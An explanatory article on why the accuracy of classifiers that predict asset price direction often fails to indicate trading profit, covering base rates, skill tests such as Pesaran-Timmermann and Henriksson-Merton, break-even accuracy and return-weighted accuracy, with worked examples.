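# Accuracy and profitability in classifiers that predict the direction of asset returns

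## What direction classifiers predict and what traders earn

A direction classifier is a statistical model that predicts whether the price of an asset, such as a share, an index fund or a bitcoin, will be higher or lower at a stated later time. Its inputs may be past prices, trading volume, news stories or the orders waiting at an exchange. Researchers have built such models with methods ranging from simple regressions to large language models. They usually score them by accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, which traders call the hit rate.

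Even a classifier with 70 percent accuracy may not make a trader money, because accuracy measures only how often its predictions are right, while the amount gained or lost varies from trade to trade.

### From a price to a label

The return on an asset is its change in price over a period divided by the price at the start. A share that goes from 50 dollars to 51 has returned 2 percent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models for Time-Series Decision Making*, write it as

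return = (price *h* steps from now − price now) / price now

where *h* is the horizon, the length of time over which the model predicts. Horizons vary enormously. *UQ-LOB* (2026) deals with price changes over 5 to 15 seconds. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, use horizons from one trading day to 126, and Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction*, go as far as 365 trading days, almost a year and a half.

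A return can take any value, but a classifier chooses between categories, so the researcher first labels each past return. The simplest rule labels a return "up" if it is above zero and "down" (or "not up") otherwise. Rises of 0.01 percent and 9 percent get the same label, so the labels don't record the size of the move.

Some researchers add a third label for moves too small to matter. *UQ-LOB* counts a price as stationary if it moves by less than a quarter of its usual variation over the forecast horizon. Others drop the small moves. *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers* (2025) follows a common rule for daily share prices, which labels a day "up" if the price rises by at least 0.55 percent and "down" if it falls by more than 0.5 percent, and leaves the days in between unlabelled. If the test days are filtered the same way, the accuracy applies only to days with a sizeable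 move, which traders can't identify in advance.

Whether a correct prediction earns money also depends on how the return is defined. Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, labels a news story by whether the company's share beats the market over the next three days. A story is therefore labelled "up" if the share falls 2 percent while the market falls 3 percent. A trader who only buys the share loses 2 percent; to earn the 1 percent difference, the trader must also bet against the market. Mostafa and colleagues define the return over a long horizon as the sum of the daily returns, which can differ in sign from the actual price change. A rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 9.5 percent sums to plus 0.5 percent, but the price ends about 0.45 percent below its starting point.

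### Long, short and the profit on a trade

A trader with a long position owns the asset and gains when its price rises. A short position gains when the price falls. To take one, the trader borrows shares and sells them, then later buys shares back to return to the lender. The *Investor Bulletin* on short sales from the SEC, the US securities regulator (updated September 2026), gives the example of an investor who borrows a share and sells it for 60 dollars. The investor gains 20 dollars if the price drops to 40 before the share is bought back, and loses 20 if it climbs to 80. Commissions, fees and interest on the borrowed share reduce the gain or add to the loss. The loss on a long position is limited to the amount invested, but the loss on a short position has no limit because the price can keep rising.

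One formula covers both kinds of position:

profit = position × later return − costs

Here the position is +1 for a whole stake held long, −1 for the same stake held short, and 0 for no trade. In the SEC's example the price falls by a third, so the short position earns −1 × −33.3 percent, a gain of 33.3 percent before costs. The word "later" matters because the trader earns only the part of the move that comes after the order goes through.

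Trading costs depend on how much the trader buys and sells. Kirtac charges a fixed rate on every change in the portfolio's weights, which is 5 basis points (0.05 percent) in the main test. Going from fully long (+1) to fully short (−1) changes the weight by 2, so it costs 0.1 percent of the stake. A trader who keeps the same position pays nothing further. A classifier that changes its prediction every day is therefore far more expensive to follow than an equally accurate one that changes it twice a year.

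*A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy* (Zhang, 2026) splits a return into its direction and its size. If a trader always stakes the same amount and always follows the prediction, then before costs a right prediction earns the size of the move and a wrong one loses it. Accuracy ignores these sizes and counts every move equally.

### Ten trades

The usual way to lay out a classifier's record is a table with four cells, predicted direction against actual direction. Take an invented record of ten trades, all with the same stake:

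| | Price rose | Price fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted up (trader goes long)** | 5 right | 2 wrong |
| **Predicted down (trader goes short)** | 1 wrong | 2 right |

The five correct "up" predictions are true positives, and the two correct "down" predictions are true negatives. The two wrong "up" predictions are false positives, and the one wrong "down" prediction is a false negative. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, which here is (5 + 2) / 10, or 70 percent.

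Now suppose that each of the seven right predictions caught a move of 1 percent, and that each of the three wrong ones met a move of 3 percent. The total is

7 × 1 percent − 3 × 3 percent = −2 percent

The trader was right in seven of the ten periods but lost 2 percent before costs, or about 2.15 percent with reinvestment after each trade. Costs of 0.1 percent per trade increase the 2 percent loss to 3 percent. Someone who held the asset through the same ten periods would have broken even, because the rises and the falls each add up to 8 percent. A trader who did the opposite of every prediction would have been right 30 percent of the time and gained 2 percent before costs.

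The problem comes entirely from which moves the classifier predicted wrongly. The average move in the example is 1.6 percent. If the moves it predicted correctly and incorrectly had been the same size on average, the trader would have earned 70 percent of 1.6 minus 30 percent of 1.6, which is 0.64 percent per trade, or 6.4 percent over the ten. Zhang needs a similar assumption, that whether a prediction is right is unrelated to how far the price moves, to derive a formula linking accuracy to the quality of a price forecast. The assumption is convenient for the mathematics, but a trader has to check whether it holds.

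A classifier can be right about an asset's direction even when buying the asset loses money on average. If an asset has a 70 percent chance of rising 1 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling 3 percent, "up" is the correct prediction, but the average return is −0.2 percent. In explaining how a price forecast becomes a yes-or-no question, Wang and colleagues make the general point that the average outcome and the probability of a rise are different quantities, and that the same price history can lead to different answers depending on which one is being predicted.

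Profit can't be calculated from the four cells of the confusion matrix alone, and estimating it from them can give badly wrong results. *Forecasting Economically Significant Bitcoin Moves* (2026) uses a classifier to predict whether bitcoin will rise by more than 5 percent within seven days. It sets the confidence required to buy by maximising a profit formula: the number of true positives times 5 percent, minus 0.1 percent for every trade. In this formula, a wrong prediction costs only the fee, but a real trader would also bear any fall in bitcoin's price that week, which could be 10 percent. The same formula, applied to the ten trades above with a 1 percent gain for each correct prediction, gives a profit of 6 percent, but the trader lost 3 percent.

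### When a profit is an edge

A trader's profit does not necessarily come from the forecasts. A trading edge is an expected return, after costs and adjusted for risk, above what the trader could earn without the forecast. For shares and index funds, that baseline is usually the return from buying and holding the asset, which takes no model and hardly any trading. Stock markets have tended to rise over long periods, so a strategy that is long most of the time will often make money even if its predictions are poor.

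In *High-performance stock index trading*, Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis (2019) trained a neural network on past prices and tested it on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from January 2010 to May 2018. The network predicted the next day's direction correctly 51.05 percent of the time, and a statistical test showed no real skill at predicting direction. Buying a fund that tracks the index whenever the network predicted a rise, and selling whenever it predicted a fall, returned 83.56 percent over the period, while simply holding the fund returned 136.4 percent.

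They then applied a different trading rule to the same model's predictions, buying only when the size of the predicted return was in a range that had been profitable in the past. This rule returned 339.6 percent. Accuracy was 51.05 percent under both rules because the predictions were the same.

The strategy's return of 339.6 percent, against 136.4 percent for holding the fund, is a smaller advantage than it looks. It leaves out transaction costs, and the strategy's returns were much more volatile, with a yearly standard deviation of 24.3 percent against the fund's 14.9. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free interest rate by that standard deviation, was 0.8 for the strategy and 0.7 for holding. On the three other US indices, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was no higher than that of holding. Franzoni (2026), in university lecture notes on market efficiency, requires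 anyone testing a trading strategy to state what information it may use and how they will measure risk, and to count trading costs. By that standard, the S&P 500 result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence.

A portfolio with equal amounts long and short, like the one Kirtac builds from news stories, gains little from a general rise in the market because the two sides largely cancel. Its returns should therefore be compared with the interest on cash, adjusted for any other risks the portfolio carries, rather than with the returns from buying and holding.

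### The accuracies that studies report

Zhang puts the typical accuracy of financial direction forecasts between 55 and 60 percent, citing Bustos and Pomares-Quimbaya's *Stock market movement forecast* (2020), a review of studies from 2014 to 2018. Many newer methods score lower. In *TRACE* (2026), eight methods of predicting the next day's direction for individual shares score between 51.7 and 55.1 percent. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), language models reading about the companies in Spain's main share index reach 55.4 to 57.9 percent, depending on how the question is worded. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction* (2025) compares 35 models, with accuracies from 44.06 to 57.04 percent and an average of 50.43. Wang and colleagues got 50.3 percent on three US shares from Jev, a commercial model that picks between given answers.

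Low figures are unsurprising in a market where many people look for the same patterns. When a pattern predicts a rise, people who notice it buy, and their buying raises the price until little of the rise is left to predict.

Several recent studies report accuracy of 70 percent or more, which is unusually high. Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman (2026), in *Adaptive Regime-Aware Stock Price Prediction Using Autoencoder-Gated Dual Node Transformers*, report 72 percent for 20 large US shares. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, gets 71.09 percent from a plain logistic regression on an S&P 500 fund, while three more complex models get between 52.8 and 61.2 percent on the same days. Kirtac's best model reaches 78.7 percent with a licensed news service, but 61.2 percent when the method uses public news and prices. *SPH-Net* (2025) reports 96.12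 percent for Tesla shares, which is so far above the other results that a testing error is a more likely explanation than a discovery.

Test conditions can raise accuracy considerably. Three leading language models score 78 to 82 percent in tests by Guo and colleagues, who used the known outcomes to keep only cases in which the evidence available at the time pointed towards the later price move. On the same cases, a simple momentum rule, which bets that recent price trends will continue, scores 60 percent, already the top of the typical range.

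A rough calculation shows why a genuine 70 percent accuracy would be so valuable. If a share moves 1 percent on an average day, and errors are again assumed to be as likely on small moves as on large ones, trading on a classifier with 55 percent accuracy earns 0.1 percent of the stake per day before costs, or about 25 percent over a year of 252 trading days. At 70 percent accuracy it earns 0.4 percent a day, or roughly 100 percent a year. Hardly any investor earns that year after year, so when a study reports such an accuracy, there is reason to ask what else may explain it. The link between accuracy and profit also depends on the base rate (how often the price would have risen anyway), the size of the moves, whether the move can still be traded once the forecast exists, the costs, the size of each position, and chance.

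## Base rates: the accuracy available without skill

If an asset rises in 60 percent of the months in a test, a forecaster who predicts "up" every month is right 60 percent of the time without knowing anything about when the price will rise. That 60 percent is the base rate, the frequency of the more common outcome in the period tested. A model's accuracy means little until it is compared with the accuracy of always predicting "up" on the same dates.

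### How often US shares rise

For daily moves the base rate is only a little above half. According to Crestmont Research's *Percentage Positive and Negative Days Across Various Periods* (2025), the S&P 500 rose on 53.7 percent of trading days between 1951 and 2024. The share varies more in single years, and was 59.7 percent in 2019 and 43.0 percent in 2022. In 2019, 2020 and 2021, always predicting "up" for the daily index would have scored within the 55 to 60 percent range that Zhang gives for typical published accuracies. In 2022 always predicting "down" would have been right 57.0 percent of the time, but nobody could have known in January that it was the better constant prediction. A model with 50 percent accuracy that year would still have beaten always predicting "up", the benchmark a trader could actually have used.

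The figure is higher over a month. *Forecasting Stock Price Changes* (Rodríguez and Sosvilla-Rivero, 2006) reports that the S&P 500 beat the riskless interest rate in 59.6 percent of months from 1968 to 2002. The share of months with any gain would be slightly higher. For calendar years, Dimensional's *The Rewarding Distribution of US Stock Market Returns* (2026) lists 75 rises in the 100 years from 1926 to 2025 for an index of the whole US market. A Wealth of Common Sense's *The Ups and the Downs of the Stock Market* (2026) counts 73 rises in the 99 years from 1928 to 2026, assuming 2026 ends with a gain.

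The base rate grows with the horizon because the average return builds up in proportion to time, while the random moves around it partly cancel and grow only with the square root of time. Suppose that yearly returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 15 percent. A return of zero then lies 8/15, or 0.53, standard deviations below the mean, and 70 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point. Over *T* years, if returns in different periods are independent, the formula is

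share of rises = Φ(0.53 × √*T*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean.

| Horizon | Share of rises by the formula | Share observed |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 51.3% | 53.7% (1951–2024) |
| One month | 56.1% | 59.6% (1968–2002, above the riskless rate) |
| Six months | 64.7% | |
| One year | 70.3% | 75% (1926–2025) |
| 365 trading days | 74.0% | |
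| Five years | 88.3% | |

The observed shares are higher than the formula gives, partly because the market's average return was higher than 8 percent (Dimensional puts it at 10.2 percent) and partly because real daily returns cluster more tightly around their centre than a normal curve, so a small upward drift makes more days end in a rise. But the pattern is the same. At 365 trading days, the longest horizon Mostafa and colleagues use, a classifier with 70 percent accuracy on an index like this one would do worse than always predicting "up".

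At very short horizons, always predicting the more common direction is only slightly more accurate than guessing at random. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) tested nine deep-learning models on cryptocurrencies, exchange rates and share indices, forecasting 4 and 24 time steps ahead. Their average accuracies all fell between 49.6 and 50.9 percent.

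### An accuracy of 80 percent in a rising market

Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, investigated a case of this kind. TimesFM is a general-purpose forecasting model that Google pretrained on time series. An early version fine-tuned on share prices had appeared to predict direction with about 80 percent accuracy, while later versions scored closer to 50 percent. Cheung was suspicious of the higher figure.

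To recreate it, Cheung trained the model on the rising market from 2014 onwards and tested it on 2024 to 2026, using companies that were not in the training data. At a horizon of 128 trading days, about six months, the model was right 62.6 percent of the time, while always predicting a rise was right 70.4 percent of the time. At eight days the gap was wider, 55.9 against 68.4 percent. The original figure of 77.8 percent came from only about 45 test windows and did not reappear on the full set of shares.

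Cheung therefore reports excess accuracy, which is the model's accuracy minus that of always-up on the same windows. Across three test periods between 2020 and 2026, the fine-tuned model's excess accuracy at 128 days was −8.1 points on NASDAQ-100 companies and −1.7 points on S&P 500 companies. At shorter horizons it ranged from −2.4 to +6.1 points, and the margins of error all included zero. Cheung does not claim statistical significance at 128 days, where there are few independent windows. Fine-tuning reduced the errors in TimesFM's price forecasts, but only to about the level of a naive forecast, and it gave the model no skill at predicting direction.

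Cheung used the companies that belonged to each index when the data were collected, so firms that dropped out after their shares collapsed are missing. This pushes the base rates up, because always-up is right more often among the survivors than it would have been for a trader picking from the 2020 list.

### A record of 200 months

Take an invented model that predicts the direction of a share index for 200 months, of which 144 turn out to be rises.

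| | Market rose | Market fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted up** | 132 right | 48 wrong | 180 |
| **Predicted down** | 12 wrong | 8 right | 20 |
| **Total** | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The model is right in 140 months, an accuracy of 70 percent. Always-up is right in 144, or 72 percent.

The two-point gap comes entirely from the 20 months in which the model predicted "down". Each correct "down" gains the model one correct prediction relative to always-up, and each wrong one loses one. With 8 right and 12 wrong, the model ends up four behind. A classifier beats always-up only if more than half of its "down" predictions are right.

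That is a demanding standard, and a model can miss it even if its predictions contain some information. The market fell in 8 of the 20 months for which this model predicted a fall, or 40 percent, compared with 28 percent of all months. A better baseline for measuring information is a guesser who predicts "up" in 90 percent of months, as often as the model does, but picks the months at random. The guesser correctly predicts a rise in 0.9 × 0.72 of months and a fall in 0.1 × 0.28, for a total accuracy of 67.6 percent. The model's accuracy of 70 percent is 2.4 percentage points higher.

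Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, devised a test of whether such a gap is larger than luck would produce. Write *A* for the accuracy, *u* for the share of periods in which the price rose, *f* for the share in which the model predicted a rise, and *n* for the number of periods. Then

*G* = *uf* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *f*)

*V* = *G*(1 − *G*) / *n*

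*W* = [(2*u* − 1)² *f*(1 − *f*) + (2*f* − 1)² *u*(1 − *u*)] / *n* + 4*uf*(1 − *u*)(1 − *f*) / *n*²

*S* = (*A* − *G*) / √(*V* − *W*)

*G* is the guesser's accuracy. *V* is the variance that *A* would have if the model were only guessing, and *W* is the variance of *G*, which is itself an estimate from the same sample. Here *G* is 0.676, *V* is 0.001095 and *W* is 0.000734, so

*S* = 0.024 / √0.000361 = 1.26

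For a model without information, *S* roughly follows a standard normal distribution. Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test* explains that only large positive values are evidence of skill. The usual cut-off is 1.645, which a guesser passes one time in twenty. A guesser would reach 1.26 or more about one time in ten. The invented model may have some skill, but 200 months are too few to tell.

*S* is undefined for the always-up forecaster. When *f* is 1, *A* equals *G* and *V* equals *W*, so *S* is zero divided by zero. This makes sense because constant predictions provide no evidence about whether predictions move with the market. Always-up has higher raw accuracy than the model, but the Pesaran-Timmermann test measures whether predictions and outcomes move together, and it provides weak evidence of this for the model and none for always-up.

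### Rises and falls counted separately

Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, start from the same table but split it by what the market did. They take the share of falls that the forecaster predicted correctly and the share of rises that the forecaster predicted correctly, and add the two. A perfect forecaster scores 200 percent. A forecaster with no information scores 100 percent, however often the market rises. For the invented model the sum is

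8/56 + 132/144 = 14.3 percent + 91.7 percent = 106.0 percent

which is just above the no-skill level. The two parts also show where the accuracy of 70 percent comes from. The model catches nearly all the rises, mostly by predicting "up" nearly all the time, and misses six falls in seven.

Always-up catches every rise and no falls, so the shares of rises and falls it catches add up to exactly 100 percent. Henriksson and Merton liken such a forecaster to a stopped clock, and they show that accuracy above one half is neither sufficient nor necessary for a forecast to have value. In a market that rises 72 percent of the time, a forecaster who catches 95 percent of the falls and 30 percent of the rises is accurate only 48.2 percent of the time. But the two shares add up to 125 percent, and when this forecaster predicts a rise, the market rises 94 percent of the time.

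They also give an exact test, which needs no assumption about how returns are distributed. With 56 falls in 200 months and 20 predictions of a fall, a random guesser would get eight or more of the 20 right about 16 percent of the time. The model would need ten right for the chance of a random guesser doing as well to be below 5 percent. Its accuracy would then be 72 percent, the same as always predicting a rise, so a model can pass a test of timing skill without beating the base rate.

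Machine-learning researchers more often use two related measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares, hence half of Henriksson and Merton's sum. It is 53.0 percent for the invented model and always 50 percent for always-up. The Matthews correlation is the correlation between predicted and actual direction, and runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (always right). In terms of the four cells it is

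(132 × 8 − 48 × 12) / √(180 × 144 × 56 × 20) = 0.09

Cheung reports both alongside excess accuracy. Neither number includes a verdict on luck, so they need a significance test beside them.

### Timing skill that missed the falls

Rodríguez and Sosvilla-Rivero had a model that passed the Pesaran-Timmermann test but only matched the base rate. They forecast each month's S&P 500 return from eleven variables, such as the dividend yield and the gap between long and short interest rates, and re-estimated their models every month on the previous 180 months. One forecast, which averaged the models for every possible combination of the variables, got the direction right in 59.6 percent of months, the same as always predicting a rise. Its Pesaran-Timmermann statistic was 2.01, which is significant at the 5 percent level. A single model chosen by a statistical criterion was also right in 59.6 percent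 of months, and its statistic was 3.07.

The averaged forecast was right in 83.1 percent of the rising months and 25.0 percent of the falling ones, so a trader who followed it would have held shares through three-quarters of the falls. Rodríguez and Sosvilla-Rivero compared this with 5,000 simulated coin-tossers, who predict about half of the falls, and concluded that chance could explain the apparent skill. That comparison is too strict, since a fair coin also misses half of the rises. Random guesses that were "up" in about 80 percent of months, as the averaged forecast was, would have predicted only about 20 percent of the falls. The forecast probably contained some information, but not enough for its "down" predictions to be right more than half the time.

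They also tried to improve the models' predictions of falls by training them on samples with more falling months. With equal numbers of rises and falls in training, the averaged forecast correctly predicted 50.0 percent of the falls but only 45.7 percent of the rises. When three-quarters of the training months were falls, it correctly predicted 95.8 percent of the falls and 5.9 percent of the rises. Balanced accuracy stayed near 50 percent throughout, as the models had only learned to predict falls more often.

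Newer work gives little reason to expect more from monthly data. Lindenau and Demetrescu (2025), in *(When) Do persistent predictors predict stock returns directionally?*, show that the standard tests find predictability too often when the predictor changes slowly, as the dividend yield does, and its unexpected changes are correlated with unexpected returns. Using a method that corrects for this, they found that most of the variables that helped predict the sign of monthly S&P 500 returns did so only in certain periods, mainly between 1940 and 1980.

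### Forecasting the sign from volatility alone

A model can also forecast direction, and pass these tests, when the average return never changes. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, showed that volatility is enough. Volatility, the typical size of price moves, is easy to forecast because turbulent periods tend to last. And as long as the average return is not zero, the probability of a rise depends on it. In the normal case

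probability of a rise = Φ(average return / volatility)

Suppose the average return is a constant 8 percent a year, or 0.67 percent a month. If volatility is 10 percent a year, the chance of a rise in the coming month is 59.1 percent. If volatility is 30 percent, the chance is 53.1 percent, because the average return is smaller relative to the typical move. A forecaster who knows which volatility to expect can give better probabilities than one who always gives the average of 56.1 percent.

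But both probabilities are above one half, and they stay there at any volatility as long as the average return is positive. The best direction prediction is "up" every month, and the expected return is 0.67 percent every month. A trader who goes long when a rise is more likely than a fall never changes position. A risk-averse trader may want a smaller position in turbulent months, but can choose its size using a volatility forecast, without a classifier.

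Suppose that a classifier predicts "up" in calm months and "down" in turbulent ones, and that each kind makes up half of the sample. It correctly predicts 52.7 percent of the rises and 53.5 percent of the falls. Henriksson and Merton's sum of these two percentages is 106.2 percent, almost the same as for the invented model above, and with enough months the Pesaran-Timmermann test would reject the hypothesis that the classifier is guessing. A trader who sold short on the "down" predictions would still lose 0.67 percent a month on average. Henriksson and Merton's result that forecasts with a sum above 100 percent have value doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the chance of a correct forecast doesn't depend on how far the market moves.

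The threshold in the label also affects how much volatility helps to predict it. Hong and Chung (2003), in *Are the Directions of Stock Price Changes Predictable?*, show that if the threshold is the long-run average return instead of zero, and returns are symmetric around that average, volatility no longer helps. With a threshold far above the average, it helps a great deal. In the example, the chance of a monthly gain of more than 5 percent is 6.7 percent when volatility is low and 30.8 percent when it is high. The bitcoin classifier in the previous section, which predicted rises of more than 5 percent within a week, could therefore look skilful just by recognising volatile weeks. In daily data on five US share indices, Hong and Chung found that past volatility helped to predict large moves but not whether the return would be above zero.

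### Profit below the base rate

A model can be less accurate than always-up and still earn more, because avoiding a few crashes can make up for missing many rises. Suppose the trader with the 200-month record holds the index after each "up" and moves into cash, earning no interest, after each "down". The trader misses 12 rises and avoids 8 falls. If the missed rises average 2 percent and the avoided falls 6 percent, the trader gives up 24 percentage points of return and avoids losing 48. The trader finishes 24 points ahead of holding the index throughout, although the model is two percentage points less accurate than always-up.

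Those 20 months contain 12 rises and 8 falls, so the trader beats the index only if the avoided falls are, on average, more than one and a half times as large as the missed rises. If every move in the record were 3 percent, the index would return 1.32 percent a month and the trader 1.26 percent.

Even then the forecasts would have some value, which Henriksson and Merton measure using put options. A put option pays out when the market falls. They show that a trader who switches between shares and riskless securities earns the same on average as someone who keeps a fixed part of the money in shares and receives some put options for free. For this model the fixed part is 91.7 percent, and the options cover 6.0 percent of the stake. With 3 percent moves, the fixed holding alone earns 1.21 percent a month and the options add 0.05 percentage points. The trader earns less than someone fully invested,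 but more than someone with only the fixed holding.

Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis's network was right on 51.05 percent of days in a decade when the S&P 500 rose on 54.9 percent of them, so always predicting a rise would have been more accurate. One of their trading rules still returned more than the index before costs. In Hong and Chung's tests, by contrast, the more accurate models tended to earn higher risk-adjusted returns.

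The argument shows only that such a model could be profitable. Anyone who relies on it has to show that the model's correct "down" predictions coincide with the large losses, and there are few of those to learn from. A Wealth of Common Sense counts five calendar years since 1928 in which the US market lost 25 percent or more, three of them in the 1930s. In the 200-month record, the whole argument depends on eight falls, and a single fall of 20 percent would account for almost half of the savings.

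### Single shares and relative labels

The base rates so far are for a broad index. Single shares behave differently, because a few gain enormously and the typical one does not. CXO Advisory, a research service, summarises a study by Hendrik Bessembinder of 25,967 US shares from 1926 to 2016, in which a single share beat Treasury bills (short-term government debt) in 47.8 percent of months, 51.6 percent of years and 49.5 percent of ten-year periods. So the base rate for a randomly chosen share hardly grows with the horizon. In Cheung's test, always-up was right 70.4 percent of the time over six months. Much of that accuracy came from a strong market and the absence of failed companies from the sample, even allowing for the different measures: Cheung counted any gain, while Bessembinder counted only gains above the Treasury bill return.

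The base rate changes again when the label is whether a share beat the market. According to the investment adviser IFA, Bessembinder's later study of 29,754 US shares found that 48.2 percent had a positive return over their lifetimes but only 27.6 percent beat the market. The big winners pull the market's return far above that of the typical share. Predicting that every share would lag the market over its lifetime would have been right 72.4 percent of the time, with no knowledge of any company. The imbalance is much smaller over the three days that Kirtac uses for news stories, but the benchmark is still the frequency of the more common label, which may well be "down".

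Researchers can remove the problem by labelling each share according to whether its return is above the median for the same period. About half of the shares are then labelled "up", whatever the market does and however long the horizon, so always predicting "up" scores 50 percent. An accuracy of 53 percent on this label is three percentage points better than guessing, but for the next day's move in the S&P 500 it is slightly worse than always predicting a rise.

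## The size of gains and losses

The accuracy a trader needs to make a profit depends on how much the right predictions earn and how much the wrong ones lose. If gains are three times as large as losses, a trader can make money by being right only 30 percent of the time.

### Break-even accuracy

Suppose a trader always stakes the same amount. Write *p* for the accuracy, *W* for the average gain on a right prediction and *L* for the average loss on a wrong one. Before costs, the average profit per trade is

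*pW* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Setting this to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even accuracy:

break-even accuracy = *L* / (*W* + *L*)

In the ten-trade record of the first section, *W* was 1 percent and *L* was 3 percent. The trader needed to be right 75 percent of the time to break even, but was right 70 percent. If the gains and losses had been the same size, any accuracy above 50 percent would have been profitable.

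Price Action Lab's *High Accuracy Predictions Are Not Always Profitable*, a post by a seller of trading software, extends the formula to the profit factor, which is the sum of all gains divided by the sum of all losses:

accuracy = profit factor / (profit factor + *W*/*L*)

A trader whose average gain is 1.5 times the average loss has to be right 57.1 percent of the time to gain two dollars in total for every dollar lost. If the average gain is only a fifth of the average loss, a trader who is right 82 percent of the time still loses money, with a profit factor of 0.9.

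A trader can also raise accuracy without any skill by choosing when to close a position. Suppose a trader buys a share and sells it once it has gained 1 percent or lost 4 percent, whichever happens first. If the price moves in small steps with no tendency to rise or fall, the trade earns zero on average, so the gain must come first 80 percent of the time (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0). If the trader instead sells at a gain of 1 percent or a loss of 9 percent, accuracy rises to 90 percent and the average profit is still zero.

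Price Action Lab tested exits like these on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In data from 2000 to 2010, it found 82 rules with a 1 percent target, a 4 percent stop and at least 90 percent winning trades. Combined and run on data from 2011 to March 2019, the rules made money but did worse than the fund. Their yearly growth divided by their worst fall from a peak was 0.32, against 0.64 for holding the fund. Price Action Lab then set both exits at 3 percent and accepted a lower share of winners. It found seven rules, none with more than 71.06 percent winners, and their ratio was 0.69. This is only one test, by a company with a product to sell, but the more accurate rules clearly did worse.

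### Accuracy weighted by returns

Return-weighted accuracy, written *q* here, counts each prediction in proportion to the size of the move:

*q* = total size of the moves predicted correctly / total size of all moves

In the ten-trade record, the seven correct predictions were on moves of 1 percentage point each, for a total of 7, and the three wrong ones were on moves of 3 points each, for a total of 9. So *q* is 7/16, or 43.75 percent, while plain accuracy is 70 percent.

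The link to profit takes one step. Let *M* be the average size of a move, ignoring its sign. With equal stakes the trader gains the share *q* of all movement and loses the rest, so before costs

average profit per trade = *qM* − (1 − *q*)*M* = *M*(2*q* − 1)

For the ten trades, this is 1.6 × (0.875 − 1) = −0.2 percent per trade, or a loss of 2 percent in total. The break-even level of *q* is always 50 percent, while that of plain accuracy depends on the sizes of the gains and losses.

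The two kinds of accuracy differ by a single term:

*q* = *p* + (covariance between being right and the size of the move) / *M*

If the classifier's correctness is uncorrelated with the size of the move, the covariance is zero and *q* equals *p*. For the ten trades the covariance is −0.42, so *q* is 26.25 percentage points below the accuracy, *p*.

Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, made the covariance zero by scattering correct forecasts at random over the year. They took the daily prices of corn and soybean futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a crop at a fixed price on a later date, generated artificial forecasts that were right a chosen share of the time, and simulated 5,000 years of trading at each level of accuracy. At 70 percent accuracy, forecasts for one 1988 corn contract were worth about 11,100 dollars a year after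 costs to a trader who hardly minds risk, and forecasts for one soybean contract were worth about 44,500 dollars because the soybean contract's value moved much more. For corn, every 5 points of accuracy added roughly 4,300 dollars, so value rose almost linearly with accuracy, as the formula above implies when *q* equals *p*.

Errors in real forecasts are not randomly distributed across trades. *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies* (Jordà and Taylor, 2010) gives the example of a strategy that gains a penny on each of 99 trades and loses a dollar on one. It is 99 percent accurate but loses a cent overall.

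In the main example, which is less extreme, a currency returns +2, +1, −1 or −2 percent, each a quarter of the time. Signal A always predicts the direction of the small moves correctly but is little better than a coin toss on the large ones, and signal B does the reverse.

| | Accuracy | Return-weighted accuracy | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal A** | 79.0% | 72.0% | 0.66% |
| **Signal B** | 77.0% | 84.7% | 1.04% |

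Signal B is right slightly less often but earns over 50% more. Both signals have a root-mean-squared error of 7.07. This is the usual measure of forecast error, calculated as the square root of the average squared miss.

A classifier might resemble signal A for two reasons. Large moves often follow news that was not in the model's inputs, so its accuracy on them may drop towards 50 percent. The labels also don't record the size of each move, so the usual training doesn't give large moves more weight than small ones.

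Return-weighted accuracy can also be higher than accuracy. Suppose returns follow a normal distribution whose mean is a tenth of its standard deviation. Then 50.5 percent of moves of a tenth of a standard deviation are rises, compared with 59.9 percent of moves of two standard deviations. Someone who always predicts "up" has an accuracy of 54.0 percent and a return-weighted accuracy of 56.2 percent. Whether *q* is above or below *p* therefore has to be measured for each model and market.

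### Selling options and following trends

Some trading strategies have a high or low hit rate by design. Selling put options is the standard example of a strategy with a high hit rate. The seller receives a payment, the premium, and in return must cover the buyer's loss if the price ends below an agreed level, the strike.

Take a share that costs 100 dollars and a one-month put with a strike of 95. If the share's volatility is 20 percent a year, and interest and the average return are zero, the Black-Scholes formula, the standard method for pricing options, gives a fair premium of 0.58 dollars. The seller profits whenever the share ends the month above 94.42. At the fair price that happens in 83.3 percent of months, with an average gain of 0.57 dollars, an average loss of 2.83 and an average profit of zero. If the seller receives the same premium but the share turns out to be calmer or wilder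 than 20 percent, the results are:

| Actual volatility | Months with a profit | Average profit per month |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 88.9% | +$0.27 |
| 20% | 83.3% | $0.00 |
| 25% | 77.6% | −$0.41 |

At 25 percent volatility, the seller still profits in more than three months out of four but loses money overall. In a month when the share drops to 80 dollars, the seller loses 14.42 dollars, equal to 25 months of premiums. A few calm years may contain no such month, and a seller who charges too little will then look just as successful as one who charges enough.

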